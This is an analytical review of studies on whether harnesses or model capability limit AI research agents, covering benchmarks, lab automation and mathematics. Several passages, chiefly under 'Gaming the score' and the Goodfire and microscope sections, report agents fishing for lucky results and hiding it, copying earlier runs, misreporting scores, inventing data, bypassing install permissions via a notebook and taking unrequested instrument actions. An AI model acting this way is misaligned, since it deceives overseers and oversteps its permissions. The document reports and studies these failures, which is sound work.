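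The leaderboard, *CORE-Bench Hard*, lists only one run for each of these combinations, and each task is worth about 2 points. The two 9-point losses amount to four tasks each and could be chance, but the 36-point gain amounts to 16 tasks. The run with that gain also cost less, at $87 for the whole benchmark compared with more than $150 for Opus 4.5 with CORE-Agent.

This is strong evidence that harnesses matter for a capable model, but it doesn't favour specialised ones. A general coding agent beat CORE-Agent, which the team had built for this benchmark. The team hypothesises that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may have helped weaker models and hindered stronger ones, and that Anthropic may have tuned the Claude 4.5 models to work with Claude Code.

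The score for Opus 4.5 with Claude Code rose from 78% to its final 95% after the team accepted correct answers that its software had marked wrong and removed one impossible task. Most of these errors had gone unnoticed when the best agents scored about 20%. Some appeared only because Opus 4.5 solved tasks in valid ways that the team hadn't expected. An unchanged execution contract can therefore become less accurate as models improve, so its builders need to keep checking the answers it rejects.

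METR (2026) tested the same model in the same commercial harness and found no such gain. METR measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of task the model completes with a given probability, based on how long the task takes humans. In February 2026, it compared Claude Code and Codex with two of its own general harnesses, a simple ReAct loop and Triframe. Triframe has several copies of the model propose actions and others rate them, then carries out the highest-rated one.

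METR resampled its results many times to see how much chance affected the comparison. With Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, about what we would expect from two equally good harnesses. With GPT-5, Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%. Neither difference is statistically significant, and METR had also found no major gains from commercial harnesses in earlier tests with other models.

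The commercial harnesses may have been at a disadvantage because companies design them to work with a person. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended by offering to do more, although there was no user. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code sometimes followed its to-do list to the end and submitted a poor solution instead of starting again. Giving Opus 4.5 four times as many tokens in Claude Code barely changed its time horizon, so a shortage of tokens was probably not the problem.

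If a simple loop does as well as Claude Code, the CORE-Bench jump probably happened more because CORE-Agent was limiting Opus 4.5 than because Claude Code is special. The tasks differ, so this is only a plausible reading. If it is right, a strong model needs a harness without serious faults, but refining an adequate one further often brings little.

### Harnesses that models improve

Recent gains from automatic harness design suggest that even adequate harnesses can still be improved. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the harness that *Meta-Harness* found for Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76.4%, compared with 74.7% for the hand-built Terminus-KIRA. *HarnessX* (2026) tested automatic improvement more widely, with three models on five benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.6 rewrote the harnesses, and scores rose in 14 of the 15 cases, by 14.5 points on average. *HarnessX* reports the best round of each search, so luck may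 account for some of the gain.

The weakest model, Qwen3.5-9B, gained the most on three of the five benchmarks, including 18.2 points on SWE-bench Verified. That fits the view that harnesses make up for a model's weaknesses. But Opus 4.6, a much stronger model, wrote the harness, so part of the gain may come from Opus's knowledge stored in the code.

In *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit* (2026), by contrast, models of intermediate strength gained the most. On software tasks, improved harnesses added 4.4 points for Qwen3-32B, 19.3 for Qwen3-235B and 2.6 for Claude Opus 4.6. Opus had little room to improve, while the weakest models often failed to follow the harness. *Beyond the Model* also suggests that models below some threshold of capability can't use a complex harness. Qwen3.5-9B may have done well in *HarnessX* because it is newer and follows instructions better than the larger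 but older Qwen3-32B. In the GAIA study, too, the effect of the harness had no simple relation to model strength.

The threshold seems to be higher when the harness relies on a model's judgement. *Harness-Zero* (2026) had a second copy of the agent's model review each step before the agent carried it out. Compared with an automatically optimised harness made of ordinary code, this scored 1 point higher with GPT-5.6 Sol and 4 points higher with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but 12 points lower with the much weaker Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The Qwen reviewer replaced 66% of the steps it reviewed, and its changes did more harm than good.

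A higher average success rate can also hide worse performance on harder problems. *Elicitation or Expansion?* (2026) distinguishes between solving the same problems more consistently and solving new ones. In one case, an agent with an optimised harness succeeded more often on single attempts but was less able to solve the harder problems than it was with the original harness. That trade-off could be good for routine experiments but would be bad for research that depends on a rare success.

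Models are also getting better at this kind of design. *HarnessOpt-Bench* (2026) tests how well a model can improve a working harness's results on four kinds of task, with no prescribed search method. Newer models generally do better. Some future gains from infrastructure will therefore depend on progress in models, which makes it harder to treat the two as rival investments.

### Agent S4: an agent that builds its own interface

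*Evolving Agent Interfaces* (Agashe, Yang and colleagues, October 2026) provides the most direct test of whether an agent can build its own tools. It describes Agent S4, a system that writes interfaces for desktop software and stores them in a repository, a package of functions with notes on when to use each one. The model and harness stay fixed while the repository changes, so the repository counts as a workbench under the definition used here.

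Agashe and colleagues tested it on ScienceBoard, a set of 169 tasks in six programs that include a molecular viewer, a geographic analysis package and the proof assistant Lean. The search worked as follows:

1. An agent running the open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B attempts 48 synthetic practice tasks with the current repository.
2. A second agent, running the same model, reads the records of those attempts. It adds, revises or removes functions, or combines two repositories into one.
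3. The first agent tries the new version on the practice tasks and on 15 validation tasks that the second agent never sees.
4. The validation scores determine which repositories the system develops further. After 30 rounds, the researchers test the one with the best validation score.

In one episode from a separate run on OSWorld V2, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks, the agent had to crop a watermark out of a video. With the starting repository, it clicked through the video editor's menus for 87 minutes, used all 300 of its steps and failed. With an improved repository, it wrote the edit as a project file, rendered it through a function that calls the editor's engine directly, and finished in less than half the steps.

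| Qwen3.8-27B on ScienceBoard | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Qwen CUA, with a fixed interface | 41.4% |
| Agent S4, starting repository | 55.0% |
| Agent S4, evolved repository | 58.6% |

The evolved version scores 17.2 points higher than the fixed interface. Before the evolution began, switching to a harness that can run code and adding a starting repository of 15 functions had already contributed 13.6 of those points. The evolution added the other 3.6 points, or six tasks, which could be chance. Most of the gain is therefore evidence that the interface matters, and only a small part is evidence that an agent can improve it.

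Evolving the repository helped more on OSWorld V2. On the 92 tasks not used to choose the repository, Qwen3.8-27B solved 16.3% without a repository, 18.5% with the starting one and 23.9% with the evolved one.

Agashe and colleagues then gave the evolved repository to GPT-5.6 Luna, which had not been used to build it. Luna's score on the same 92 tasks rose from 17.4% to 19.6%. They conclude that the interfaces can help other models, but a gain of two tasks is weak evidence for this. Both models also used the same harness, so the repository might not work as well with a different harness.

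On all 108 OSWorld V2 tasks, the small model with its evolved repository completed 25.9%, compared with a published 20.6% for Claude Opus 4.8, but Opus earned more partial credit (54.8% against 48.1%). The small model cost $1.30 per task and Opus cost $72.40. These results are not clear evidence that infrastructure matters more than model capability, because Opus had to work through a fixed interface. A fair comparison would give Opus the same harness and repository.

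Agent S4 supports the infrastructure view's claim that the same model can do much more with better tools. It also supports the capability view's claim that people may not have to design those tools by hand, since even a 27-billion-parameter model can extend them. However, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol produced the small model's practice tasks, and other models made the OSWorld V2 ones harder and checked them.

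The result counts more strongly against investing heavily in a hand-built laboratory workbench. If agents can write most of the functions, the builders' more lasting contribution may be the validation tasks and the scoring. Like *Meta-Harness*, Agent S4 needs a trustworthy score to choose between designs, and it hides the validation tasks from the agent that makes the changes.

### Models trained with their harness

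Another problem with comparing generations is that companies now train models to work as agents. During training, a model can learn to search a codebase, check its edits and recover from a failed command, all of which SWE-agent's commands were meant to make easier. When a recent model does well with a plain shell, it may have learned to do some of what the older infrastructure helped with, as McAteer argues. The finished model then needs less help, but it learned those habits in a training environment that is also a form of infrastructure.

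Companies can also train a model in the harness they sell with it. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues, who analysed data from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, speculate that Anthropic could train Claude inside Claude Code and adjust both together. Outsiders would find that advantage hard to copy, and a workbench built for one model might suit the next one less well. They note that Claude models do exceptionally well with Claude Code on CORE-Bench, but they can't tell from their data whether joint training is the reason. In the same data, harnesses explain more of the variation in performance than models do, after adjusting for cost and benchmark. The data don't follow harnesses over time, so they can't show whether this difference is changing.

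Models do not consistently do best in their own company's harness, though they should if joint training gave a large general advantage. GPT-5 had its best Terminal-Bench score with Codex, but Claude Opus 4.6 had its worst with Claude Code (58.0%), and Gemini 3.1 Pro had its worst with Google's Gemini CLI (59.4%). METR found no clear advantage for Claude Code or Codex either. It did not test GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 that may suit Codex better, but doubted that using it would more than double the time horizon.

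Joint training also makes the results of a crossed design harder to interpret. Suppose one company trains model A in harness 1 and another trains model B in harness 2, and each model scores 80% in its own harness and 60% in the other. Both models average 70%, and so do both harnesses, so all the variance between combinations is interaction, even though each company improved its agent by training the model. A more informative experiment would train copies of one model in different harnesses and then test every copy in every harness, including some not used in training.

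Researchers have started to improve models and harnesses together. *WHALE* (2026) combines changes to a model's weights with the search procedure from *Meta-Harness*. Researchers could still measure the effect of changing the harness after training such a system, but that wouldn't show how much the harness had contributed to what the model learned.

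## What agents' failures show

The experiments so far measure how scores change with the model, harness or workbench, while records of failed runs give evidence about where research goes wrong. If infrastructure is the bottleneck, agents should mostly fail through crashes, drift from the plan and inconsistent evaluation. If model capability is the bottleneck, most runs should finish properly but fail through poor scientific judgement, such as testing a weak hypothesis or drawing a conclusion that the data don't support.

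This test can mislead because the failures that remain depend on the infrastructure an agent already has. If a workbench prevents every crash, only failures of judgement remain, however much the workbench helped. The type of failure also doesn't determine the remedy, since a stronger model might write code that doesn't crash, and a better check might catch a wrong conclusion.

The team that built the system or the benchmark usually also labels the failures, and outsiders can rarely check the labels. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) examined 24 research systems in *Autonomous Research Agents* and found that 83% release their code but only 38% release the random seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run. Such labels can also vary with who assigns them. In the same study, two people classifying the same systems agreed less about how autonomous a system was than about which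 files it had released.

### Runs that finish and still fail

The largest breakdown comes from *DeltaScience*, with 3,575 runs on 65 scientific tasks. Among the runs that scored zero:

- 68.4% ran to completion but failed the scientific checks
- 28.2% ran out of time
- 3.4% ended in a refusal or a harness error

The team concludes that scientific judgement is a bigger bottleneck than tool use. The labels are fairly objective, but the conclusion depends on why the completed runs failed. Three systems scored zero in all 165 of their runs on the 11 chemical synthesis tasks, which the team attributes to harnesses that couldn't work the specialised tools. Even if every run in the benchmark had scored zero, 3.4% of them would be only about 122, so at least 40 or so of these harness failures must be counted among the completed runs or the timeouts. The 68.4% may therefore include many failures that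 better infrastructure would fix.

Timeouts are just as hard to attribute to either the model or the harness. The two GPT-6.2 systems timed out or hit an error in only 3% to 5% of runs, compared with 32% for GLM 5.3 with ZCode. That looks at least partly like a difference in capability, and the team says weaker systems got stuck retrying because they had no sensible rule for when to stop. The harness also seems to matter, since HY4 timed out or hit an error in 15% of runs with one harness and 6% with another.

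In one task that shows a failure of judgement, agents had to design a porous material that releases one substance and retains another. Several submitted designs that met every overall limit but left seven small blockages in one pore. These raised the energy barrier to release from 0.36 to 1.16 electronvolts, so almost nothing escaped. A tool that reported the barrier in each pore might have exposed the problem, but its builders would have had to anticipate it.

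Poor judgement by agents doesn't automatically count against the infrastructure view. *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (Ferreira da Silva, Abolhasani and colleagues, 2026), a roadmap published by Oak Ridge National Laboratory, argues that the difficulty of verifying discoveries limits autonomous science more than raw model capability does. In DeltaScience, though, the checks existed and caught the failures, but the agents couldn't see the checks because the verifier runs in a separate sandbox. Access to the verifier would give agents useful feedback, but also a score to exploit.

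The repeated runs help separate unreliability from inability. GPT-6.2 Astra with Codex, the best system, passed 60.0% of tasks at least once in five attempts (pass@5) and 49.2% every time (pass^5). It passed 55.7% of individual attempts. If better infrastructure made it succeed every time on the tasks it could already pass, its success rate would rise by only about 4 points, to 60.0%. About 90% of its failed attempts were on tasks it never passed. Kimi K3.1 Pro with Kimi Code passed 50.8% of tasks at least once but only 29.5% of attempts, so the same consistency would raise its success rate by about 21 points.

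So making runs more consistent matters much more for the weaker system. Infrastructure can also extend a system's abilities. Changing HY4's harness raised the number of tasks it passed at least once from 19 to 29.

### Ideas and execution

In tests of machine learning research, execution has been a larger part of the problem. *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) used five papers that leading AI conferences had singled out in 2025, keeping each paper's data, baseline methods and scoring scripts but removing the new method. An agent running GPT-5 had 12 hours and $10 in model fees to beat the strongest baseline, and it tried each paper three times.

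The agent could evidently produce a strong result, but it beat the baseline in only 1 of 15 runs and completed 26.5% of the sub-tasks on average. Its one success was a method for explaining predictions about time series. That method scored 0.589 on one measure, well above the 0.463 of the paper's own method, but 0.525 on another, below the baseline's 0.573.

From the records of more than 35 runs, Garikaparthi and colleagues identified seven recurring types of failure:

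- **Overconfidence:** the agent builds on a hypothesis without basic checks, such as reproducing the baseline.
- **Surface tuning:** it adjusts settings when the approach itself needs to change.
- **Experiments that aren't comparable:** it changes several things at once or alters the evaluation.
- **Settling too early:** it keeps patching the first approach that runs.
- **Poor use of time:** it starts expensive runs before checking that the code is correct.
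- **Lost track of parallel experiments:** it no longer knows what it has tried or what failed.
- **Context limits:** irrelevant output fills the context window, and summaries drop important details.

An execution contract should prevent experiments that aren't comparable, and a good runner could check code early and keep a record of parallel experiments. Overconfidence, superficial tuning and settling too early look more like poor judgement. The study doesn't report how often each type of failure occurred, so it's unclear whether the failures that better tools could address did more damage than the failures of judgement.

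Some failures would have been easy for software to catch. In one run, a Claude Code agent spent an evening checking a training log at least six times, though the log hadn't changed since 12:57 that afternoon. The agent noticed the old timestamp, guessed that the output was delayed, and kept waiting for a job that had crashed. A job runner that reports stalled jobs would have saved hours.

But extra tools didn't always help. When the researchers gave the GPT-5 agent a tool for running experiments in parallel, it completed only 11.2% of the sub-tasks. In one case, it mistook empty logs for failure and cancelled three training jobs after 52 minutes.

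Garikaparthi and colleagues also tested whether the agent simply lacked good ideas. They told it the core idea of the missing method, without code or settings. It completed 56% of the sub-tasks, about twice as many as without the hint, but still beat no baseline on the main sub-tasks. They ran the hinted agent only once per paper, so the improvement could be partly luck. On a reinforcement learning task, the agent described the idea correctly, but its program never generated the artificial training data that the method relies on. It scored 71, compared with 4,101 for the original method.

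Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, report a similar problem with newer models and far more computing time. Working for the research group Epoch AI, they gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 GPU-hours to invent a way of improving a trained model. They compared the results with a human method from a recent paper that neither model had seen. In that method, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

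GPT-5.6 Sol's technique achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but it slowed training. Adjusting for time reduces the figure to 15%. The technique also seems to have been copied from existing methods. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance.

Two later models had probably seen the paper in training. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by partly rebuilding the human method, while Fable 5.1 tried to implement it but stopped after several bad results. Neither matched the original. Fable 5 also fell short when the researchers gave it the paper's text, so having a good idea is evidently not enough, even for a frontier model.

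Poor execution isn't necessarily evidence of poor infrastructure. A workbench can supply data loading, baselines and scoring, but the agent still has to write and debug the code for a new method, which is the most original part of the work. A stronger model would probably help most with that part. A runner could at least show that the code isn't working, for instance by reporting that a program has generated no data.

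### Good engineering and rejected papers

The balance between failures of execution and failures of judgement seems to be changing as models improve. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes four attempts by a chain of six agents to produce a machine learning paper. Three failed during implementation or evaluation. Recurring problems included drift from the planned method and loss of memory over long tasks, much as the infrastructure view predicts.

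A few months later, agents in another study did all the engineering and still failed. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took research questions from two unpublished conference papers and asked the papers' authors to review the agents' answers. One question was about the structure and control of the personas that language models adopt. The other was about detecting when new tabular data no longer resembles the data a model was built to handle. Claude Opus 4.8 had six days and $3,000 in model fees for each question, and ran in OpenClaw, a general-purpose harness.

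The agents searched the literature, repaired broken GPU set-ups and ran hundreds of experiments. People had to patch one bug in the harness, but the agents overcame every other technical obstacle. Before the experiment, 9 of 11 collaborators had expected them to get stuck on errors. Yet the original authors scored the agents' two papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents started with sensible hypotheses, similar to the authors' own, but dropped them after small tests on hand-picked or artificial data. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after 5. The other rejected six approaches within 14 hours, with about 110 hours left, and wrote a paper arguing that no approach of this kind could work. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

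Kirgis and colleagues attribute the failures to five causes: poor judgement of what makes publishable research, uncreative responses to problems, reluctance to start again, poor awareness of time and money, and drift from instructions. A harness could enforce some of the instructions, such as the page limit. Both papers exceeded it, which would have led to rejection without review.

One of the authors' main objections was to the choice of data. A workbench might help with that too, because a catalogue of real datasets, like TSFLab's, would make it easier to avoid artificial ones. However, when Kirgis and colleagues repeated the table experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, that agent found a suitable real dataset by itself. Otherwise it failed in much the same way, although it spent its whole model budget in just over two days instead of leaving most of it unused. The failures therefore don't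 seem to come only from OpenClaw or only from Opus 4.8.

Feedback can identify an agent's poor judgement without leading the agent to correct it. The agents could send drafts to AI reviewers, including a copy of the model that saw only the finished paper. Across 15 rounds, this copy never accepted a draft, and it raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but they never revisited the design of the research. It's unclear how good the AI reviewers were, since they never saw a paper that deserved acceptance.

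This is the clearest evidence that capability can be the bottleneck, but it covers only two research questions, and neither set-up included a workbench for the field. The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers and had already answered the same questions in their own way. The coauthors also disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity or judgement, or had become locked into an early belief. These explanations suggest different remedies, since a harness that makes an agent start afresh might help one that is locked into a belief but probably wouldn't help one with no better ideas.

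### Making agents explore

Kirgis and colleagues had tried to make their agents explore for longer. An agent wasn't supposed to start writing its paper in the first 48 hours, but a second agent could waive the rule if it judged the exploration sufficient. A stricter rule might have worked better.

*Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (Kang, Li and colleagues, June 2026) found that strictness matters. In the study, agents chose training data for a model that answers questions about images. In the main task, an agent picked 10,000 examples from a pool of 665,000. Fixed software checked the selection, trained the model and scored it on eight benchmarks. The agent had nine more rounds to improve its selection.

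Fewer than 10 of more than 500 rounds crashed. All four models did better on average than the best of ten random selections. Claude Code with Opus 4.7 averaged 33.7, compared with 33.3 for the best published method using the same amount of data. That small lead may be partly luck, because the agents chose their best round using the same benchmarks that produced the final score.

The research itself was less impressive. In one typical session, Claude Code tried two kinds of selection in the first two rounds, then spent the other eight mostly adjusting how many examples came from each source. Claude Opus 4.7 labelled half of the rounds shallow, meaning they made small reactive changes with little reasoning behind them. The same model had run the session, so the exact share may not be reliable, but the repetition is obvious from the list of changes.

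Kang and colleagues then added instructions to the harness. A list of possible strategies and optional summaries of research papers made little difference to this habit. The instruction that worked required the agent to cite an earlier method in every round, implement it and adapt it to the task. Under the strictest version, the agent combined a preference for examples the model finds difficult with a filter for noisy ones. This combination beat the published methods while using a tenth as much data.

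Kang and colleagues conclude that agents can already run the experimental loop but need this kind of structure to do reliable research. It seems plausible from this that stronger models can handle execution, while open-ended research also needs a better harness. But the study doesn't show that model capability made execution reliable. The agents worked through a narrow interface that checked every dataset before training, so the workbench may have contributed as much as the models to the low crash rate.

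Wen and colleagues found that a fixed workflow hurt their agents, which also seems to conflict with this result, but the two studies imposed different restrictions. Wen and colleagues fixed the order of work, so agents had to continue with ideas they already doubted. Kang and colleagues required each idea to have a basis in earlier research, which pushed the agent out of its habit of adjusting the same few numbers. This requirement might help less on problems where earlier methods are misleading.

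### Gaming the score

An agent may also understand the task but choose to raise its score without doing better research. In Epoch AI's test, GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better result. Their records show that they knew this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described the repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out of its own.

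An agent can make real progress on a task while also gaming its rules. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* describes a contest to train an image classifier to 94% accuracy as quickly as possible. Fable 5 achieved the best result but also gamed the rules. A stronger model may therefore need more careful checking, even when some of its improvements are real.

Isolation prevents the simplest forms of cheating. During early tests of ResearchGym, a Claude Code agent couldn't generate the data it needed, so it searched the computer, found the files of earlier runs and copied their results. The researchers stopped this by giving every run its own closed workspace. DeltaScience keeps its reference answers and scoring scripts in a sandbox that the agent can't reach. The software in Kang and colleagues' benchmark rejects training examples that overlap with the test questions.

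A closed workspace doesn't ensure honest reporting. Another ResearchGym agent was working on a system that matches images with text. One version found the right text for 79.0% of images but the right image for only 0.1% of texts, and a second version did the reverse. The agent reported the two high scores as if they came from a single method. The researchers noticed and discarded the result. Kang and colleagues' set-up makes this kind of misreporting much harder, because the software trains one model on the submitted data and runs all the benchmarks itself.

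Chen and colleagues' project showed that isolation can't stop agents from trying run after run until one does well by chance. A runner could instead repeat promising methods with new random seeds and report the average, but this would take more computing time.

Even an accurate score can leave out large errors. In a DeltaScience task on the shape of the plasma in a fusion reactor, agents had to estimate the plasma's boundary at 212 moments. A submission passed if the 95th percentile of its errors was no more than 33.83 millimetres. One passed with 33.08, although its worst error was 62.53. Nothing suggests that the agent exploited this rule deliberately, but an agent that knew the rule could ignore the worst 5% of moments without affecting whether it passed.

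Kirgis and colleagues found no significant gaming. Their agents dropped attractive claims that the evidence did not support, and the main agent caught five cases in which its helpers had invented or misreported results. The agents were working towards a reviewer's judgement of a whole paper, which may be harder to game than a single number. Expert review is also much slower and can take days per paper, whereas an automatic score can guide hundreds of experiments.

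## Case reports from laboratories and mathematics

An invalid action in a physical laboratory uses up material or damages an instrument, whereas a failed run on a computer wastes only computing time and the agent can usually start again. If infrastructure is the bottleneck, laboratory agents should do well when software checks their actions in advance, even if the model makes mistakes. If capability is the bottleneck, stronger models should propose few invalid actions, and they should do good research with very little infrastructure in a field like mathematics. Very few controlled comparisons seem to test these predictions, so most of the evidence comes from reports on single systems.

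### Checking experiments before robots run them

In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues connected OpenAI's GPT-5 to an automated laboratory run by the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. The task was to lower the cost of cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins without living cells. The reaction needs a DNA template, a lysate (the contents of broken-open bacteria) and a mixture of salts, sugars, amino acids and other ingredients. GPT-5 looked for the recipe with the lowest cost per gram of a standard fluorescent protein.

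1. GPT-5 designs a plate with 384 small wells. Each plate tests 78 recipes, with four copies of each, alongside controls.
2. A program written with Pydantic, a Python library for validating data, checks the design. It verifies the layout, the controls and the number of copies, and confirms that every ingredient is available and within the permitted volumes.
3. Ginkgo's software turns a valid design into instructions for the robots, using protocols that Ginkgo's staff wrote.
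4. The robots mix the ingredients, incubate the plate, usually for 20 hours, and measure how much protein each well produced.
5. GPT-5 receives the results, writes a notebook entry about them and designs the next plates.

This interface is narrow because GPT-5 fills in a form and never programs a robot. Smith and colleagues think the restriction kept GPT-5 working on the biology when it might otherwise have been debugging robot protocols.

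In six rounds over six months, the laboratory tested 29,527 different recipes on 480 plates. The best recipe cost $422 per gram of protein, compared with $698 for the best published one, and produced 27% more protein per litre.

Smith and colleagues found fundamental design flaws in only two of the 480 plates. In one, GPT-5 overrode the required volume of a buffer to make room for other ingredients, which overfilled the wells. The researchers then added a check for this. In the other, a unit conversion error left the wells with only glucose and ribose, so they produced no protein. The robots made that plate without difficulty. The program was built to catch designs that the laboratory can't carry out, so a design can pass without making biological sense.

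The 0.4% error rate covers only designs that passed the check. The researchers generated twice as many designs as they needed because some failed, but they don't report how many. If the check rejected nearly half, it prevented much waste, but if it rejected 1%, it added little to what GPT-5 could do alone. The rejection rate would therefore be a better measure of the interface's value than the error rate.

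It's also unclear how much of the saving is due to GPT-5. The cheapest mixture cost about $1,280 per litre, $390 less than the published one. In the published recipe, everything except the lysate and DNA cost about $140 per litre, so at least $250 of the saving must come from using less lysate and DNA. The standard protocol seems to have fixed those two amounts for every reaction, so GPT-5 probably didn't choose them. GPT-5 did find recipes that produced more protein from the same amounts, but people improved the lysate and the DNA template partway through the study.

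The largest improvement came in the fourth round, when the better lysate and DNA arrived and GPT-5 gained internet access, data analysis software, more detailed measurements and the paper containing the best published recipe. Any of these changes could have caused the improvement.

A narrow interface excludes some good ideas, such as new loss functions in CamylaNet. Here, GPT-5 could use only the ingredients on a list, but it could write freely in its notebook, where it proposed more than 20 others. The researchers bought those that were commercially available and added them to the list, and several appear in the best recipes. Letting an agent request changes it can't make itself seems an easy way to recover some of the ideas that a narrow interface excludes, as long as someone reads the requests.

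### Agents operating a microscope

The agents in Mandal, Soni and colleagues (2025), *Autonomous Microscopy Experiments through Large Language Model Agents*, controlled their equipment much more directly. They operated an atomic force microscope, which moves a very fine tip across a surface to measure its shape, sometimes down to single layers of atoms. The system, AILA, has a planner that passes work to one of two agents. One writes and runs Python code that controls the microscope, and the other analyses the images. If the code fails, AILA returns the error log and lets the model try again up to 20 times.

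Mandal and colleagues tested four models from 2024 on 100 tasks, with three attempts at each. GPT-4o did best and completed 65%, while GPT-3.5 Turbo completed 33%. Faulty code caused 21.7% of GPT-4o's attempts to fail, even with the instrument's documentation and repeated tries at repair.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed in 51.7% of attempts, although it had led earlier tests of materials knowledge. More than half of its failures came from sending work to the wrong agent, such as giving an experiment to the agent that analyses images. That mistake is possible only because the harness divides the work between agents. But removing the division doesn't seem to have helped. On a subset of ten tasks, a single agent with all the tools did about as well as the two-agent version for most models, and worse for GPT-4o (58% compared with 70%). Claude also got similar results when the researchers rebuilt its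 setup with the Model Context Protocol. They conclude that the model was at fault, which seems reasonable, though ten tasks is a small test.

Some agents also took actions nobody had asked for, which Mandal and colleagues call "sleepwalking". GPT-4o was told only to change the cantilever, the small arm that holds the tip, but it also moved the tip, which could have damaged the tip or the sample. In another task, when told to capture an image and calculate friction, it also performed extra actions. An agent can do this and still return the right answer, so a completion rate based only on the answer would miss the problem.

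The researchers' main safeguard was to hide the documentation for critical operations, such as aligning the laser, and to instruct the model to use only documented commands. Like autoresearch, this relies partly on the model following instructions, because it might still produce an undocumented command from its training or by guessing. The safeguard also wouldn't have stopped the unrequested tip movement, because most experiments require moving the tip. Preventing that mistake requires task-specific permissions, such as a rule that locks the tip while the agent changes the cantilever.

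GPT-5 had two flawed plates out of 480 at Ginkgo, whereas GPT-4o made frequent coding errors. Ginkgo's narrower interface could explain the difference, but so could model capability, since GPT-5 is much stronger than GPT-4o. The tasks also differed, as GPT-5 was designing plates and GPT-4o was operating a microscope.

### A notebook instead of a narrow interface

Restrictions matter less where mistakes do little harm. Goodfire, a company that studies how neural networks work internally, uses agents to run experiments on models. Goodfire's *You and Your Research Agent* describes what its researchers learned over several months of working with models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5. Their biggest lesson was to give the agent direct access to a Jupyter notebook, a document made of blocks of code that run one at a time and keep their results in memory.

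An agent that works with ordinary scripts may spend several minutes loading a large model, hit a trivial error in the next line and have to start again. In a notebook, the model stays loaded, so the agent can correct and rerun only the block that failed. The notebook also keeps the code, figures and comments together. Goodfire's agents tended to leave behind many near-identical files with confusing names when they used scripts.

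This is evidence that infrastructure matters, but not that it should be specialised or narrow. A notebook is a general tool that can run any Python code, and researchers in many fields already use it. It helps because feedback comes faster and the agent can build on earlier steps. It also accidentally widened the range of actions available to agents. When permission settings stopped them from installing software through the command line, some noticed that they could install it through the notebook. Restricting one tool may be useless if another can run arbitrary code.

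The notebook didn't solve the problem of judging results. Goodfire points out that a software agent can run tests to check whether its code works, while research has no such automatic check. Its agents were too optimistic. Some invented data when a bug blocked the real experiment, some presented weak results as meaningful, and some accepted an accuracy of 100% that came from a bug. Goodfire expects many of these problems to disappear as models improve, and meanwhile uses a second model to criticise the agents' work. It reports examples but no error rates, with or without the second model or the notebook.

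### Mathematics and the proof checker

In mathematics, software can check a result completely. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 papers by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 open problems. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took as much computation as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63% of the 372 problems are fully solved and another 27% are solved in special cases.

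This case best supports the view that model capability matters more. The model produced original research on hundreds of problems, apparently without a workbench for each branch of mathematics or a long prescribed procedure. It fully solved about 6% of the problems it tried, which is remarkable for problems that mathematicians had left open, though it would be a poor rate for routine work.

However, mathematics may already have the best workbench of any field. About 45% of the papers came with code for Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. If a step fails, Lean reports where it failed and what remains to be proved. Few laboratories can offer structured feedback of that quality. Lean also qualifies as an execution contract, because the rules are fixed and everyone who checks the same proof gets the same result. Agents in several machine learning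 studies submitted work repeatedly in the hope of a lucky score, but an agent can't get a false proof accepted that way.

Like autoresearch, Lean restricts only the scoring, so the agent can use any argument that it can express in the language. Lean's standard library, Mathlib, is closer to TSFLab's catalogue of methods because it supplies definitions and theorems that people have carefully checked.

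How much the October results depended on Lean is a separate question. A proof checker like Lean can help while a model is being trained, while it searches for a proof, or only afterwards, when others want to verify the proof.

In two earlier releases, according to OpenAI, the translation into Lean came after the results had been found. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reports that in August a model found ten results using about $2,000 worth of tokens. People then wrote up the results with the model's help, and finally the model translated the arguments into Lean. In September, OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem of whether smooth fluid motion can break down. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, quotes OpenAI as saying that the agents reached the solution after about 88 hours and that the Lean version took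 another 17.

The October release fits this pattern, since more than half of its papers had no Lean code. OpenAI promised to add more code as it became available. The model can evidently find a correct argument without a finished formal proof. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026), written by specialists in this kind of formal proof, describes AI as remarkably good at proving theorems "both formally and informally".

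OpenAI must also have had some way of choosing results on 372 problems from 4,000 attempts, and for many of them it can't have been a complete Lean proof. The company's informal judgement seems to have become more reliable. In February, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) reported that at least five of a model's ten proofs were probably correct, and that one the company had first believed correct was wrong. In the first four days after the October release, OpenAI withdrew three proofs and repaired 14 others.

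The three withdrawn papers had no Lean code, but this is weak evidence that Lean prevented such errors in the rest. Three papers chosen at random would all lack Lean code about 17% of the time. The three papers were also withdrawn because of a sign error, so they may not be separate failures. The better reason to trust the Lean proofs is that the computer has checked every step.

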